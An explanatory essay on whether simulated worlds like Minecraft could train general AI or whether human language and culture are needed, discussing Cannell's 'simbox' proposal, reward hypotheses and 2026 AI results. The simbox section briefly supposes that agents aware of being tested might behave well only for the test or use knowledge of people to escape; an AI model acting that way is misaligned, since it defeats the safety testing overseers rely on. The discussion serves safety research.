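# Rich and impoverished training environments for general AI, and whether Minecraft-like worlds are enough

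## Training environments and the abstractions they contain

A training environment is what an AI system learns from, either a dataset it predicts or a world it acts in. Environments differ in how much of other minds' thinking they already contain. English text is full of concepts that people developed over thousands of years, while a simulated landscape may contain only physics, objects and rules. Researchers disagree about whether such a landscape could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can learn and perform about the full range of cognitive tasks people can. Their usual example is Minecraft, a video game in which players take apart and rebuild a world of blocks. There are two versions of the question. The first is whether an agent could become generally intelligent in such a world from scratch, starting with random weights and no human text, recordings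 or demonstrations. The second is whether it could do so if it were given human language at the start.

There are two main ways to learn from an environment. Reinforcement learning means learning by acting and receiving rewards for results. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual loop. The agent receives an observation, updates its internal state, and picks an action according to its policy, the rule (in practice usually a neural network) that maps states to actions. The environment returns a new observation, a reward function scores the step, and the loop repeats. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from a starting state $s_0$:

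$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Because the formula adds up rewards over the whole run, an action that earns no reward now can still be worth taking if it leads to reward a thousand steps later. The agent can learn without being told which action was correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with a child who learns to ride a bicycle without a mathematical model of balance. However, someone still has to supply the reward function $R$, even for most agents that start from scratch.

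Self-supervised learning needs neither rewards nor actions. The system sees part of the data and predicts a held-back part, such as the next word of a text. Training raises the probability it gives to the true continuation, which amounts to lowering $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. A language model is a neural network that developers first train in this way on human text, and then usually train further by reinforcement learning. The text is a fixed record, so the learner cannot act on it and see what happens. But training covers every page, including those the learner might not have found on its own, whereas an agent in a world gets only the experience that its own actions lead to.

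An agent can learn by both prediction and reinforcement learning in the same world. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent first learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next given an action. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. Dreamer 4 later collected diamonds in the actual game, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having played the game during training.

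### Minecraft as a research world

Each new game of Minecraft generates a practically endless landscape of one-metre blocks, with forests, deserts, oceans and mountains. Players can break most blocks and move them elsewhere. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, count about 30 kinds of creature and over 350 recipes for turning materials into new items. Players also have to eat, and they can die from drowning, falls or fights.

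The standard survival mode has no score, so researchers must add a goal to use reinforcement learning. The best-known goal is to obtain a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, built a public contest around it and rewarded a sequence of 12 milestones ending with the diamond. The player hits a tree to get a log, turns the log into planks and some of the planks into sticks, and makes a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks and uses it to mine stone. The player then uses stone to make a furnace and a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots, which the player combines with sticks to make an iron pickaxe that can mine a diamond. The contest awarded 1 point for the log, 256 for the iron pickaxe and 1,024 for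 the diamond. Hafner and colleagues later gave 1 point for every milestone.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes for all this, which is a small part of the game. Guss and colleagues count 371 items in the full hierarchy and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to cover it.

What an agent sees, and which keys it can press, varies from study to study. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, stayed close to the human interface. Their agent saw only the game's picture, shrunk from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which the menus were still readable. Twenty times a second it chose from nearly the same controls as a human player:

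- W, A, S and D to walk, space to jump, shift to sneak and control to sprint
- E to open the inventory, Q to drop an item, and 1 to 9 to choose what to hold
- the left mouse button to attack, the right one to use or place something, and mouse movement to look around or move the cursor

To craft anything, the agent had to drag icons around a menu or click through the game's recipe book. Collecting even one log took 60 attack actions in a row when the agent was already facing the tree. An agent that chose to attack at random half the time would have a $(1/2)^{60}$ chance of doing this, or about one in $10^{18}$.

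The agent of Hafner and colleagues, an earlier version of Dreamer, had a much easier interface than the one Baker and colleagues used. Its picture was smaller (64 by 64 pixels), but it also received exact counts of over 400 items, the identity of the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath levels. It could craft an item with one action, without dragging anything. The researchers also changed how blocks break so that the agent did not have to hold a key down for long. Dreamer learned without human recordings, but people had adjusted the world for it, so its results do not carry over directly to the interface that Baker and colleagues used.

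Agents that hunt for diamonds normally play alone, but Minecraft also runs on shared servers, where players build together, trade, fight and type messages to each other. Guss and colleagues mention two earlier multiplayer contests, one in which pairs of agents cooperated on a task and another in which groups of agents played three small games. They also ran a public server to record human play and collected over 60 million pairs of game states and actions. An agent using the keyboard controls from Baker and colleagues could send almost no messages on an ordinary server, because the researchers left out free typing.

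### The exchange of November 2022

The disagreement about such worlds appears in brief in the comments on Jacob Cannell's post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, better known as "LOVE in a simbox is all you need". Cannell proposes developing brain-inspired AGI inside sealed simulations and testing there, safely and repeatedly, whether it cares about others.

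Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, objected that training agents entirely in simulation wastes computing power compared with training on human data. Cannell did not see why it would be wasteful, and cited VPT and EfficientZero, which learns Atari games from very little play. Janus, a pseudonymous language model researcher, replied that both had learned in toy environments, and that a simulation fit for AGI would probably have to be a "rich domain", which would take more computing power to run. Cannell answered that multiplayer Minecraft may already be complex enough, even though it looks crude.

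janus then agreed that Minecraft was complex enough in principle, as was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. janus suggested that richness might therefore be the wrong distinction, and that it mattered more whether an environment already contains abstractions adapted to intelligence, as human language does. On this revised view, an environment is rich or impoverished depending on whether it contains such abstractions, regardless of its complexity.

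### Rich domains and ready-made concepts

The phrase that janus gave up already had a technical meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, calls a domain rich relative to human intelligence if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if people cannot easily use its known mechanics to rule out that some event will happen or that someone will reach some goal.

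In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe containing only a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. This "logical" chess is not a rich domain, but real-world chess is. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists extra ways to win a real game, such as annoying or drugging the opponent, bribing the referees, or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. Logical chess presumably meets the first of the conditions for richness, since nobody can search all its lines of play, but it fails the second because its rules allow none of those tricks. Yudkowsky's example of an indisputably narrow domain is logical tic-tac-toe.

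Yudkowsky defined "rich" to address a safety problem, which is whether people can foresee everything that a system smarter than they are might try. Neither condition in the definition involves words, teaching or anything else that a learner could pick up ready-made. An uninhabited planet is a rich domain because real physics leaves so much to try, but it contains no ready-made concepts. A deck of flash cards that pairs a hundred pictures with their English names is about as narrow as tic-tac-toe, yet every card carries a concept that somebody else formed. Yudkowsky's definition and janus's revised line therefore sort environments differently, and accepting that Minecraft is vast doesn't settle what it would teach.

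A pre-built abstraction is a concept that intelligent beings have already formed and that the learner finds in its environment, such as a word, a numeral or a written instruction. The sentence "stone needs a pickaxe" is an example. An agent that lacks this sentence can hit a stone block with its bare hand for several seconds, watch the block break, and get nothing. It cannot tell from the screen whether this was the wrong sort of block or whether holding one of several hundred items would have helped. It most likely has no pickaxe, because a pickaxe has to be made by arranging planks and sticks in the right pattern at a crafting table, and an agent that does not know what a pickaxe is for has little reason to make one.

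The sentence removes most of this search. It groups grey blocks near and far, in sunlight and in caves, under one name, groups a family of tools under another, and states a condition that holds everywhere in the game. A learner could also guess from it that iron needs a pickaxe, which is true, although a wooden one is not enough. The sentence helps only a learner that already connects the words with the things, because a system that has never linked "stone" to those grey blocks has only a string of 21 characters to work with.

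An environment can contain more or fewer such abstractions. Even Minecraft without people contains some, because its designers drew an icon for each item and wrote a recipe book. The item counts given to Dreamer added more by sorting the agent's possessions into over 400 kinds before it had learned anything. The table lists this property alongside expressiveness. An environment is expressive if its rules allow very complex structures and strategies, whether or not anything in it would teach them.

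| Environment | Expressive | Stocked with pre-built abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No; every game ends within nine moves | No |
| Game of Life | Yes | No |
| Minecraft without people | Yes | Barely: icons, item counts, a recipe book |
| Minecraft with players and a wiki | Yes | Yes: conversation, buildings, written instructions |
| Internet text | Yes in what it describes, though a learner that only predicts it cannot act on anything | Yes, more than any other environment here |

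Cannell's phrase "multiplayer Minecraft" could fall in either Minecraft row. If the other players are people who talk, the agent learns from human language and is no longer starting from scratch in the strict sense. If the others are agents that also began with random weights, the world offers rivals and partners but hardly any ready-made concepts, at least until the agents form some of their own. (Cannell did expect people to teach language to agents raised in simulation, just not by feeding them the internet.)

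### Three separate questions

Cannell and janus agreed that Minecraft is complex enough in principle to contain general intelligence. Whether an environment rewards general intelligence, and whether training would find that intelligence, are separate questions.

Minecraft could contain general intelligence, in the sense that its rules leave an agent room to use it. Human players use their general intelligence in the game and do not run out of things to do. Tic-tac-toe leaves no such room, because an agent can play perfectly by following a short list of moves.

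Whether Minecraft rewards general intelligence depends heavily on the goal researchers set. If the goal is to obtain a diamond, an agent with a reliable digging routine scores as well as one that could also plan a city or explain the rules to a beginner.

Training can also fail to find behaviour that an environment allows and rewards. The 2019 contest gave more reward for the diamond than for all the other milestones together, and Guss and colleagues still judged it practically impossible for an agent to get one by naive random exploration. With the human interface, such an agent has practically no chance of getting even its first log. If it faced a tree and took 20 actions a second, pressing the attack button at random half the time, it would need about 3.7 billion years on average to hit the tree 60 times in a row.

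## The case that a complex simulated world is enough

Cannell's argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that a simulated world could produce general intelligence starts from the view that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine. On this view, evolution supplied an architecture and a way of learning, and most of what an adult can do comes from the size of the brain and the experience it has had. He notes that the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up, which suggests to him that human abilities did not need new machinery. He also notes that if a brain gets no visual input, the regions that normally process sight can learn to interpret echoes.

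Cannell then argues that artificial neural networks are learners of the same broad kind. Networks trained to predict images or text develop internal features that resemble those in the corresponding parts of the brain, and the resemblance generally increases with network size. A big enough network with a suitable architecture and the right experience should therefore be able to do what a child's brain does.

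He doesn't think this experience has to be very realistic. An agent that grew up in a cartoon world would learn cartoon physics and be no less intelligent for it. If he is right, Minecraft's crude blocks are no obstacle. Like a video game, the simulator can also compute in detail only what some agent is looking at, so the computation needed depends mostly on the number of agents and hardly at all on the size of the world.

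The rest of the case is extrapolation. Researchers began with Atari games, moved on to Minecraft, and can build more complex worlds as computers get faster. Cannell calls this the traditional route of the AI company DeepMind: design a brain-like learner, test it in a simulated world, improve the design and move to a harder world. He expects the route to pass through something like animal intelligence first. People in the simulation would then teach the agents language by talking to them, as adults do with a child. This extrapolation seems to be the weakest step. Successes in ever harder games show that researchers can find learners for those games, but they don't show that what an agent learns in one is of much use anywhere else.

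Cannell thinks that training data completely limits what an agent can do in practice. He suggests that if John von Neumann had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become someone like Plato, but would more likely have become a farmer. A simulated world could therefore be enough to produce an agent with human-level potential, but the agent would still need modern knowledge to become a scientist. The simplest world Cannell proposes is a text adventure run by a language model, and human writers would supply the later ones with histories, religions and systems of magic. An agent would meet pre-built abstractions almost everywhere in these worlds, so his full proposal involves much more than learning from physics and objects.

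### Where the reward would come from

Cannell's answer to the missing score in a game like Minecraft is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will observe later. The usual formula considers the sequences of actions $A$ that an agent could take from a state $s$ and the later observation $S'$. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information the agent could achieve between them:

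$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

In a world without randomness, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. An agent that can reach 8 different situations has 3 bits of empowerment, and a new tool that lets it reach 64 raises this to 6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to make a pickaxe even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Cannell argues that brains evolved drives of this kind because reproduction, which natural selection favours, lies too far in the future to guide everyday learning. He also counts curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions, as a form of empowerment.

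This could help make Minecraft reward general ability, since tools, food and allies help with almost anything an agent might want later. It is less clear that training would produce that ability. With only 10 actions to choose from, three seconds of play at 20 actions a second allows $10^{60}$ possible sequences. The agent can't try them all, so it has to estimate its empowerment from a learned model of the world, and if it has never held a pickaxe, its model leaves out what pickaxes do. Cannell accepts that the principle is simple but hard to implement efficiently.

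*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) puts less weight on the choice of reward. David Silver had played a leading part in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of his co-authors, is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They hypothesise that an agent could acquire most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, including language and social skills, by maximising reward in its environment. Researchers more often give each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception, as McGill University lecture slides on the paper point out. Silver and colleagues think one simple reward could drive all of these abilities. To get food, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. They also imagine a robot rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To maximise its reward, it might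 have to understand tides, persuade people to help it and eventually build a company.

The pebble example works because the robot lives in the real world. In a tank with ten pebbles and nothing else, the same reward would teach it only to pick up ten pebbles. In a passage that appears in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), Silver and colleagues suggest that if an agent's experience is varied enough, even a goal such as survival may require it to achieve a great many subgoals. They do not give a test for which worlds are varied enough.

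They also allow plenty of human input. The agent's environment can include teachers and libraries, and people can supply the reward. They doubt only that a fixed collection of human data would be enough by itself, because such data mostly helps with problems that people have already solved in it.

### Objections to "Reward is enough"

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it without specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because if an agent fails to become generally intelligent, a defender can always blame the learner for being too weak or the world for being too simple. Silver and colleagues had conceded that they could not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and that learning would fail in some artificial environments.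 They offered only a conjecture about what powerful learners would do in complex environments. This makes their claim more modest, but researchers still can't use it to tell in advance whether Minecraft is complex enough.

Glukhov (2022) argued in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation is an incomplete account of intelligence and overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour through past rewards and punishments. The comparison seems only partly fair, because Silver and colleagues allow an agent to build up knowledge, make plans and imagine the consequences of its actions. They use reward to explain why it would develop these abilities, which can still be complicated.

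Other critics accept that reward matters but deny that a single number can represent it. Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals and people balance several objectives and that AI systems should represent them separately. An animal looking for food also has to avoid predators, and the right balance changes when it gets hungrier. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can combine several objectives with different weights, but fixed weights cannot produce every possible compromise between them.

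In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including two of the four "Reward is enough" co-authors, proved a related mathematical limit. Some simple tasks have no matching reward function if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent on a ring of squares should keep moving in one direction, and either direction is fine. If always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise both earn the maximum, then both moves must be optimal on every square, so an agent that keeps turning round would also earn the maximum. The problem disappears if the state includes the agent's previous move. Researchers can make this change, and can give an agent several rewards, without changing its world, so these objections do little to weaken the claim about environments.

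### Who makes the lessons

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers should build algorithms that produce general AI instead of designing its parts by hand. Such an algorithm would search for good network architectures and learning rules, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune's precedent is evolution, a simple process that eventually produced human minds by running on an enormous scale. His plan does not depend on human data, but it calls for generated environments because agents might not learn the right lessons in one fixed world. POET, a program by Clune and colleagues, illustrates the idea on a small scale by generating obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeping those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.

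A later experiment on prediction gives this idea some support. According to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Kfir Dolev, Yoav Levine and colleagues trained two models together from scratch. One wrote short computer programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first model got feedback on how much its sequences helped the second learn, and gradually chose better ones. With more computing power, the second model got steadily better at predicting text, images, music and DNA that it had never seen in training. The models were small, and the researchers stress that the method cannot teach facts about the real world. Prediction is also far from general intelligence, but the result shows that training material made without human data can be useful outside the system that produced it.

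In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that an AI that imitates people also learns their mistakes. A system trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events through spirits, and it would need to test its ideas against the world to move past such explanations. They predicted that experience would eventually provide far more training data than people have provided, as The Decoder also recounts in *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. But they accepted human data as a starting point. One of their main examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

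They also meant mostly experience of the real world. They wrote that agents trained in simulations had mastered closed problems with precise rewards but had not progressed to open-ended ones. Sutton has since gone further. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", according to which the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep learning. Sutton's support for learning from experience therefore doesn't make him a supporter of Minecraft-like worlds.

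Silver's new company is taking a stricter approach. He left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training or imitation and could rediscover language, science and mathematics, then go beyond them. If that description is accurate, even language would have to come from the agent's own experience. But Huang and Lin also say that the agent would learn in "a world built to teach it", and another investor, Lightspeed, refers to "engineering environments" that return signals to the agent. The designers of such worlds could put a great deal of human knowledge into the tasks and feedback without using any human text as training data.

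Investors have shown confidence in Ineffable Intelligence, but it does not appear to have published any results yet, so there is no experiment to show whether its approach works. It raised \$1.1 billion in April 2026 at a \$5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six more people whom it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that began by imitating human games and went on to beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

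### Whether a child's upbringing is a fair model

Cannell's comparison with a child is appealing because every generally intelligent adult was once a baby who had never seen the internet. But unlike a network with random weights, a baby starts with a brain whose architecture, learning rules and drives evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers also give an artificial agent an architecture, a learning rule and a reward, but nobody knows how close these come to what a baby inherits.

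Cannell thinks the inherited part is fairly simple. He describes crude circuits in older parts of the brain, such as one that makes newborns respond to anything resembling a smiley face. These circuits help the brain find the much better face detectors it later learns, and connect them to instincts. He would look for a suitable design by trial and error, raising agents with different architectures in simulation and keeping what works. This search would take the place of the evolution that shaped the child's brain, and would be added to each agent's own learning. So even if one agent needed only 20 years' worth of experience, as Cannell guesses, finding the right design could take many such lifetimes.

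A child also grows up among people who name things, answer questions, correct mistakes and pass on concepts that the child would be very unlikely to invent alone. Cannell's proposal includes such people, so the comparison supports it reasonably well. The comparison offers little support for the claim that a world with only physics, objects and rules is enough.

Evolution is the better precedent for a world without teachers. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues use it to explain their investment in Ineffable. They point out that minds arose on Earth with no earlier intelligence to imitate. This is good evidence that general intelligence can exist in a world without pre-built abstractions, that such a world can reward it at least once, and that a blind search can find it. But that world was a planet full of competing species, and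 the search ran for billions of years. It doesn't follow that Minecraft would produce general intelligence in a population of agents that researchers could afford to run.

### The simbox and McCluskey's assessment

Cannell wants sealed test worlds, which he calls "simboxes", mainly for safety. People could observe how the agents treat one another, and inspect their thoughts, before deploying anything in the real world. The agents would know nothing about computers, modern science or the people watching them. If they had read the internet, they might realise they were in a test and behave well for that reason, or use what they knew about people to get out. Cannell would therefore set the worlds in a low-technology past or a fantasy setting, with magic standing in for dangerous technology. In the final test, an agent that has gained enormous power must choose between keeping it at everyone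 else's expense and giving up its life to bring the others back. Only designs that did well would go on to train with modern knowledge.

Peter McCluskey reviewed the proposal soon after it appeared and liked the testing scheme more than the wider theory. In *Blog post review*, McCluskey (2022) was "fairly confident" that toy worlds can be complex enough to train human-level AGI. He said that if an agent failed to reach human generality, he would take it as a sign that the agent needed a different design, and would not change the simulated world much. That is a reasonable working assumption for an engineer, but anyone who adopts it can no longer count failed experiments as evidence that the world is too simple.

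McCluskey's doubts were mostly about how much computing power the simulation would need. He thought a small village of agents might reveal a psychopath, but researchers would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell replied that current hardware is well suited to training many agents at once, because they can share most of their network's weights, and that the agents use most of the computing power anyway. McCluskey remained sceptical. He also worried about inherited instincts. Evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the genetic nudges that help people learn altruism, and repeating that search in simulation could take too much computing power.

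McCluskey also doubted whether simboxes could compete with other ways of training AI. He wrote that evolution probably found the most efficient way to train intelligent agents in the environments available to it, but that AI researchers are finding and creating environments evolution never had. The internet's store of human writing is one example. A developer who uses it could reach AGI long before one who waits for agents in a simulated village to grow up, even if the second approach would eventually have worked.

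## The case that human language and culture are needed

The store of human writing that McCluskey mentioned is at the centre of janus's case against the simulated route. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Over a very long time, evolution and then culture produced useful knowledge and useful ways of thinking.
2. People compressed much of this into language, which is an efficient code for passing it on.
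3. A system that learns to predict human text inherits a large part of that work.
4. A system that starts with random weights in a world without language has to redo it.
5. Redoing it would take far more computing power, unless researchers make some breakthrough in understanding intelligence or in making machine learning more efficient.

janus leaves open the possibility that training in a bare world could find general intelligence, but doubts that it would do so with a feasible amount of resources. Human language is "needed" only in this practical sense.

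Cannell agreed that AGI would need language, but he disagreed with janus about what GPT models were. janus regarded them as the only early form of AGI that anyone had built. Cannell compared them to the language areas of a brain and thought a proper agent could use such a model as a tool.

### What a learner inherits from text

Crafting in Minecraft illustrates how much searching language can save. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player puts three planks along the top row of a three-by-three grid and two sticks below the middle one. Suppose a learner has no recipe book but knows that it needs planks and sticks. It can fill each of the nine cells with a plank, a stick or nothing, which gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements, and only one of them makes the pickaxe. If it has to consider ten materials, there are $11^9$ arrangements, or about 2.4 billion. One sentence of instructions replaces the whole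 search. Whoever first worked out how to smelt iron faced a much harder search, which people can now avoid by reading a book on metallurgy.

Predicting the next word can teach a system such knowledge, even though the task sounds superficial, because good prediction often requires knowing what the text is about. For example, a chemist can see that a liquid turned blue and write it down, but a system that has to predict the word "blue" can't see the flask, so it will do better if it has learned some chemistry. Texts also include proofs, worked solutions and arguments that set out the steps of a method, and being able to carry out the method helps a system predict the next step. A predictor could therefore learn to do more than the writers can, although training isn't guaranteed to get that far.

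Better prediction also makes better compression possible. A program can store text to which a model assigns probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a continuation with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* extends this to an extreme case, in which a very powerful image compressor would have to learn to read because reading would help it compress pictures of newspapers. A massively overpowered handwriting recogniser, trained on enough handwritten treatises, might be able to hold a philosophical conversation.

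Nobody would build a chatbot this way, and the examples concern what the data would reward, which may differ from what training would find. They help explain why janus came to care more about what an environment contains than about how complex it is. An equally powerful compressor for pictures of Minecraft would learn a lot about blocks, caves and lighting, but it would have almost no text to learn from.

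### Cumulative culture

The argument depends on the premise that an individual human brain achieves fairly little without help from earlier generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello developed this idea in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999). He describes human culture as a ratchet because people copy and teach one another accurately enough that an improvement usually survives, and the next generation can add to it. Other animals also learn from each other, but they seldom build up improvements this way.

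The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), supports the premise with stories of explorers who ran out of supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived without difficulty. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that can poison people who do not prepare it properly. The explorers then made their own but left out parts of the local method. Burke and Wills died within months, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had ordinary adult brains and some education, and their lives depended on the recipe, but they couldn't work it out in time.

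Steven Pinker has a serious objection to this picture of human success. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that people evolved an unusual ability to reason about cause and effect, together with language and cooperation, and that hunter-gatherers constantly rely on this ability when they build traps or make plants edible. Someone has to think of each improvement before others can copy it. Experience with chimpanzees also suggests that the brain matters a great deal. Some have grown up in human homes and learned signs, but none has come close to a child's command of language.

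If Pinker is right, we can't conclude that every learner placed among human writing will become intelligent. His objection is weaker against janus's claim, which requires only that culture saves a capable learner a great deal of work. It also gives little reason for optimism about training an agent from scratch, because Pinker gives evolution more of the credit for human abilities and culture less, and an agent with random weights has inherited neither.

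*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* shares the premise that the ability to learn from other people's experience, beginning with language, is arguably the secret of human evolutionary success. But it describes large models as part of a line of technologies for passing on what people know, and contrasts them with hypothetical AGI. A library holds more human knowledge than any person, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. This is a useful warning that a system can inherit culture without being able to use it. But the comparison has become harder to maintain as models have begun to produce knowledge that no person had written down.

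### The chicken-and-egg problem

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AGI might work, suggested why a bare world might be slow to produce language even if a fully developed language would be very useful there. A speaker gains nothing by putting ideas into sounds unless listeners try to match those sounds to ideas, and listeners have no reason to try unless somebody is already speaking.

A simple model makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose it costs an individual $c$ to say something, in time or effort, and the individual gains $b$ if the listener understands. If a fraction $p$ of the neighbours can understand, the expected gain is

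$$p\,b - c$$

Speaking brings a net benefit only when $p$ is greater than $c/b$. If $c$ is a tenth of $b$, more than a tenth of the neighbours must already understand. The first speaker, for whom $p$ is zero, loses $c$. Natural selection and reinforcement learning both favour behaviour that already brings a net benefit, so both can fail to reach a language that would benefit everyone once they had it.

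Byrnes thought that technology posed a similar problem. People need certain mental abilities to create a technological society, but outside such a society there may be little pressure to develop them. He suspected that problems of this kind explain why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve, though he said he had not thought about it much.

An AI with access to human texts avoids this problem, because billions of speakers and a technological society already exist. Byrnes thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, showed that human language plus self-supervised learning was already enough to produce a wide range of human-like concepts. He did not think GPT-3 was an AGI, but he attributed this more to its architecture than to its environment.

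He was replying to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that environments that readily produce general intelligence may be rare. Ngo agreed with the point about language and edited his post to reflect it. He was less sure about reasoning, and thought it plausible that models trained only to predict language would stop improving before they learned to reason well.

The chicken-and-egg argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish its size. Many animals have alarm calls, which take little effort to make and are useful even if only a few neighbours respond, so simple signals can get started. The barrier is presumably much higher for grammar and abstract words. Researchers can also lower it by rewarding agents directly for understanding each other, but then they supply part of the solution themselves.

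### Recreating the source of human data

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, raised a related problem with Cannell's sealed simulations. Developers can train current models quickly because human civilisation has already generated the data, but Cannell would keep most of that data from his agents for safety. Millidge concluded that the simulation would have to recreate the process that generated the data, with many agents interacting over a long time. That would take years of simulated life if the agents learned as efficiently as people, and much longer if they learned like existing neural networks. He thought the effort would be closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent.

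Millidge suggested that researchers could run one master simulation and use its data to train many different agent designs, instead of running a new simulation for each. They would still have to run the first simulation, and its data would be of limited use if the agents in it never developed anything like science or literature.

Cannell replied that there was no separate dataset to recreate, because an agent's data would be its own experience in the world. He expected many copies to learn in parallel, which could cut training time by a factor of about 100. He also said that giving a fantasy world its own books and history would cost little.

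This is a good answer for Cannell's own proposal. If people write the books, the agents don't have to, and most of the extra resources in Millidge's argument are no longer needed. But Millidge's argument still holds for a Minecraft world with no people or human texts. A single agent's lifetime would not be enough there, because the agent would have nobody to inherit from.

### What language-first systems had achieved by late 2026

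By late 2026, systems that began with human text could do a far wider range of tasks than any agent trained from scratch in a simulated world. Some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because it consists almost entirely of abstractions that people developed and computers can check its proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. According to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express, the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

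OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported more discoveries on 26 October. One was a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves behave. That proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had previously proved it only in up to three dimensions. Another result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes. These results are strong evidence that a system that starts by imitating people can do more than repeat what they already know.

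AI agents have also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's model also scored 64.9% on a set of simulated robotics tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, so its abilities extend beyond text.

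A score of 41.3% still means most of the projects fell short of a professional's work. Research without a clear test of success has been harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a new training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

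The training data of two newer models probably included the paper on the human method. They still failed to match the method's performance, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the best score among the models by partly rebuilding the method from memory, so its result relied on earlier human work.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure. Agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped those ideas after poor tests on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half their budget for calling AI models unspent.

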